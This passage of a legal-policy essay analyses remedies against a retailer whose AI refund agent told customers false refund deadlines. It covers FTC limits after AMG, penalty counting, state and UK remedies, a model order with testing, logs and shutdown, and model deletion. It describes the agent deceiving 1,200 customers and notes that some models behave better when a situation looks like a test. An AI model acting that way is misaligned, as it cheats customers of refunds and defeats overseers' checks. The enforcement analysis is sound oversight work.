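The FTC can issue an order against the retailer after an administrative case, or ask a federal court for an injunction. Getting customers' money back is harder. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a lower-court ruling that a payday lender must pay $1.27 billion. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act authorises a "permanent injunction", which the Court read as a power to stop future conduct, not to order repayment of past losses.

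Section 19 remains available and allows refunds, damages and changes to contracts, but not punitive damages. No FTC rule covers ordinary shop returns, so in the refund case the agency would first need an administrative order and then have to meet the "dishonest or fraudulent" test.

The test is what a reasonable person would have known in the circumstances. The FTC should be able to recover the $28,000 for the last 700 messages, which the agent sent after a manager had learned the cause. The outcome is uncertain for the 100 messages, worth $4,000, sent while a single complaint was under investigation. For the first 400, worth $16,000, the FTC could argue that anyone who compared the deadline with the order record would have seen the dishonesty. The retailer would reply that no person had made that comparison, and might well win. The FTC would have a much easier case if customers were owed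 refunds for goods that never shipped, because its mail-order rule covers those refunds.

Civil penalties are generally unavailable for a first violation of Section 5. They become available when a company:

- knowingly breaks an FTC rule;
- breaks an order against it;
- knowingly does something that the FTC has already condemned in a litigated order against someone else.

The retailer would owe no federal penalties for its 1,200 messages the first time. Against a first offender, an order is more useful to the FTC than refunds, because breaching it can lead to penalties. The maximum was $53,088 per violation after the 2025 adjustment for inflation. If the retailer sent another 1,200 messages in breach of an order, and a court counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be about $63.7 million.

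### What states, victims and the British regulator can obtain

State attorneys general can usually seek an order, refunds and penalties in one case, without meeting the "dishonest or fraudulent" test. California limits penalties to $2,500 per violation. The table applies that limit and the other main remedies to the refund example.

| Who brings the case | Refunds or damages | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
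| FTC, first case | Up to $48,000 under Section 19 | None |
| State with a $2,500 limit | $48,000 | Up to $3 million |
| Customers | $48,000, or $104,000 in a state that triples losses from the 700 knowing messages | None, though the retailer may have to pay their lawyers |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | It can require the business to compensate customers | Up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

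The $3 million maximum is 62.5 times what customers lost, and a court would be unlikely to impose all of it. California judges must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the conduct was, and what the defendant can afford. A court could also choose a figure based on deterrence. If the retailer has a 10% chance of getting caught, it profits on average unless getting caught costs at least $480,000. Refunds account for $48,000 of that, so the penalty would have to be at least $432,000, or $360 per message. A judge could reasonably go higher for the 700 messages that a manager knew about.

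Job applicants receive different remedies. Under Title VII, the women in the warehouse example could win back pay and an order to change the selection method if they proved disparate impact. They could win punitive damages and compensation for distress only by proving disparate treatment, and the combined cap on these would be between $50,000 and $300,000 per person, depending on the employer's size.

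An advantage of Britain's limit is that nobody has to count messages to calculate it. A retailer with a worldwide turnover of £20 million faces a maximum penalty of £2 million whether its agent misled 12 customers or 1,200, although the number would affect how serious the authority considered the breach. For a shop with a turnover of £1 million, the maximum is £300,000.

### What counts as one violation

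The $3 million figure assumes that each deceived customer counts once. Other units are possible.

| Unit | Number in the refund example | Maximum at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to use the agent this way | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each day | 60 | $150,000 |
| Each deceived customer | 1,200 | $3 million |
| Each false sentence, if the agent repeated the deadline three times per customer | 3,600 | $9 million |

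In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's highest court counted customers, however many falsehoods each of them heard. That suits AI agents well. An agent may state a deadline once or five times depending on how the customer words a question, and the repetition does little extra harm. (California has two overlapping statutes, each with its own $2,500 penalty, so the state could ask for double.)

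The retailer would argue that it made one decision, to set a cost target, and that the 1,200 messages followed from it. But consumer law protects the people who receive a statement, and each of them lost a separate refund. Counting only the decision would also mean that the penalty per false message fell as the agent sent more of them.

Federal courts have counted violations in a similar way. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), an appeals court treated nearly 18 million promotional mailings that breached an FTC order as separate violations. The penalty was $1.75 million, about ten cents for each. A high count therefore need not produce an absurd total. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also forbids penalties grossly disproportionate to the offence.

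Logs make an agent's violations easier to count than a salesperson's. In 2022 a California appeals court cut about $42 million from a $344 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, because the state could not show what sales staff had said to doctors in conversation. Logs would show what an agent said, and software could check every deadline in them against the order record to get an exact count. If the state instead read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations and found 120 false deadlines, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,010 to 1,390, and the maximum penalty from $2.5 million to $3.5 million.

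The count of people affected should not come from the agent itself. Starbuck's complaint alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google called that statement unreliable because Starbuck himself argues that the system makes things up.

### An order for the refund agent

A court can't hold an AI agent in contempt, so an order has to bind the business that operates it. A federal injunction also covers the business's employees and any outsiders who know of the order and help violate it. An enforcer should still name the vendor in the order, or require the business to put the same duties in its vendor contract, because the vendor controls much of the testing and logging.

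Most FTC orders about AI have dealt with advertising. Workado's, for example, forbids false or unsupported claims, according to DiResta. The order against Rite Aid in 2023 is a better model. It banned facial recognition in the company's stores for five years and required testing of any similar system afterwards. Rite Aid would also have to stop using a system whose risks it could not control. An order for the refund agent might look like this in outline:

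| Term | What the retailer must do | How the enforcer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Never give a customer a refund deadline earlier than the one that applies to the order | Compare the deadlines in the logs with the order records |
| Testing | Run 300 test conversations before launch and after any change to the model, system prompt, tools or returns policy; do not launch if any contains a false deadline | Read the transcripts and add test cases that the retailer has not seen |
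| Logs | Keep messages, prompts, model versions and tool calls for five years, where the agent cannot alter them | Pick customers at random and compare their copies with the retailer's |
| Human review | Have an employee who can approve refunds read 60 random refusals a week and every complaint | See how long reviews took and how often they changed the result |
| Shutdown | Move all refund requests to staff within an hour of confirming a false deadline, until the agent passes the test again | Hold an unannounced drill |

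The terms are specific because a court can refuse to enforce an order that only demands reasonable care, as one did with the FTC's order in the LabMD case. If the agent gives no false deadlines in 300 test conversations, the enforcer can be 95% confident that it gives one in fewer than 1% of such conversations. But an agent that errs only once in a thousand conversations would still fail this 300-conversation test about a quarter of the time. The retailer could avoid many failures by adding software that blocks any message whose deadline doesn't match the order record.

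The duty to test after changes must cover changes the retailer didn't make. A developer may update its model overnight, so the contract should require the developer to notify the retailer or let it stay on the old version until the new one passes the tests. The weekly review of real refusals is necessary because some models behave better when a situation looks like a test. If 5% of refusals were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one error about 95% of the time.

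Once the order is in force, the retailer's state of mind matters much less. The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949) that civil contempt does not require a wilful violation. If the agent invents deadlines again, the retailer could not avoid contempt by showing that nobody intended it, though a judge would probably be lenient if the retailer had followed the order's testing and shutdown terms.

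### Deleting data or models

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had used photos from its app's users to develop facial recognition without clear permission. The company had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts and the models it had built from users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep what it gained from misusing them.

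That reasoning only partly fits the refund case. The retailer obtained its customers' messages lawfully, and the developer's model may serve thousands of other businesses that did nothing wrong. The FTC's current leaders, who set aside the order against Rytr as a burden on innovation, would be unlikely to seek deletion of the whole model. A narrower order makes sense if the vendor trained the model further, rewarding it for refusing valid refunds. The vendor could delete that version and the training records while the developer kept the original. If the retailer's cost target led the model to invent deadlines, deletion would achieve little, because a replacement with the same target might do the same.

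Checking a deletion is difficult because nobody can prove that no copy exists. The vendor can swear that it has deleted the files, and its cloud provider can confirm that the storage and backups are empty. An auditor can search the vendor's systems for a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, but this finds only exact copies, because changing even one number in the model changes the hash. The vendor could also have trained a new model on the old one's answers, so the order should cover models made that way.

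Another check is to replay the disputed conversations through the replacement model. If it gives false deadlines as often as the old model did, the vendor may have kept the old model or trained the new one the same way. A proper comparison requires the old model, so a court should have an independent custodian keep one sealed copy until every related case is over.
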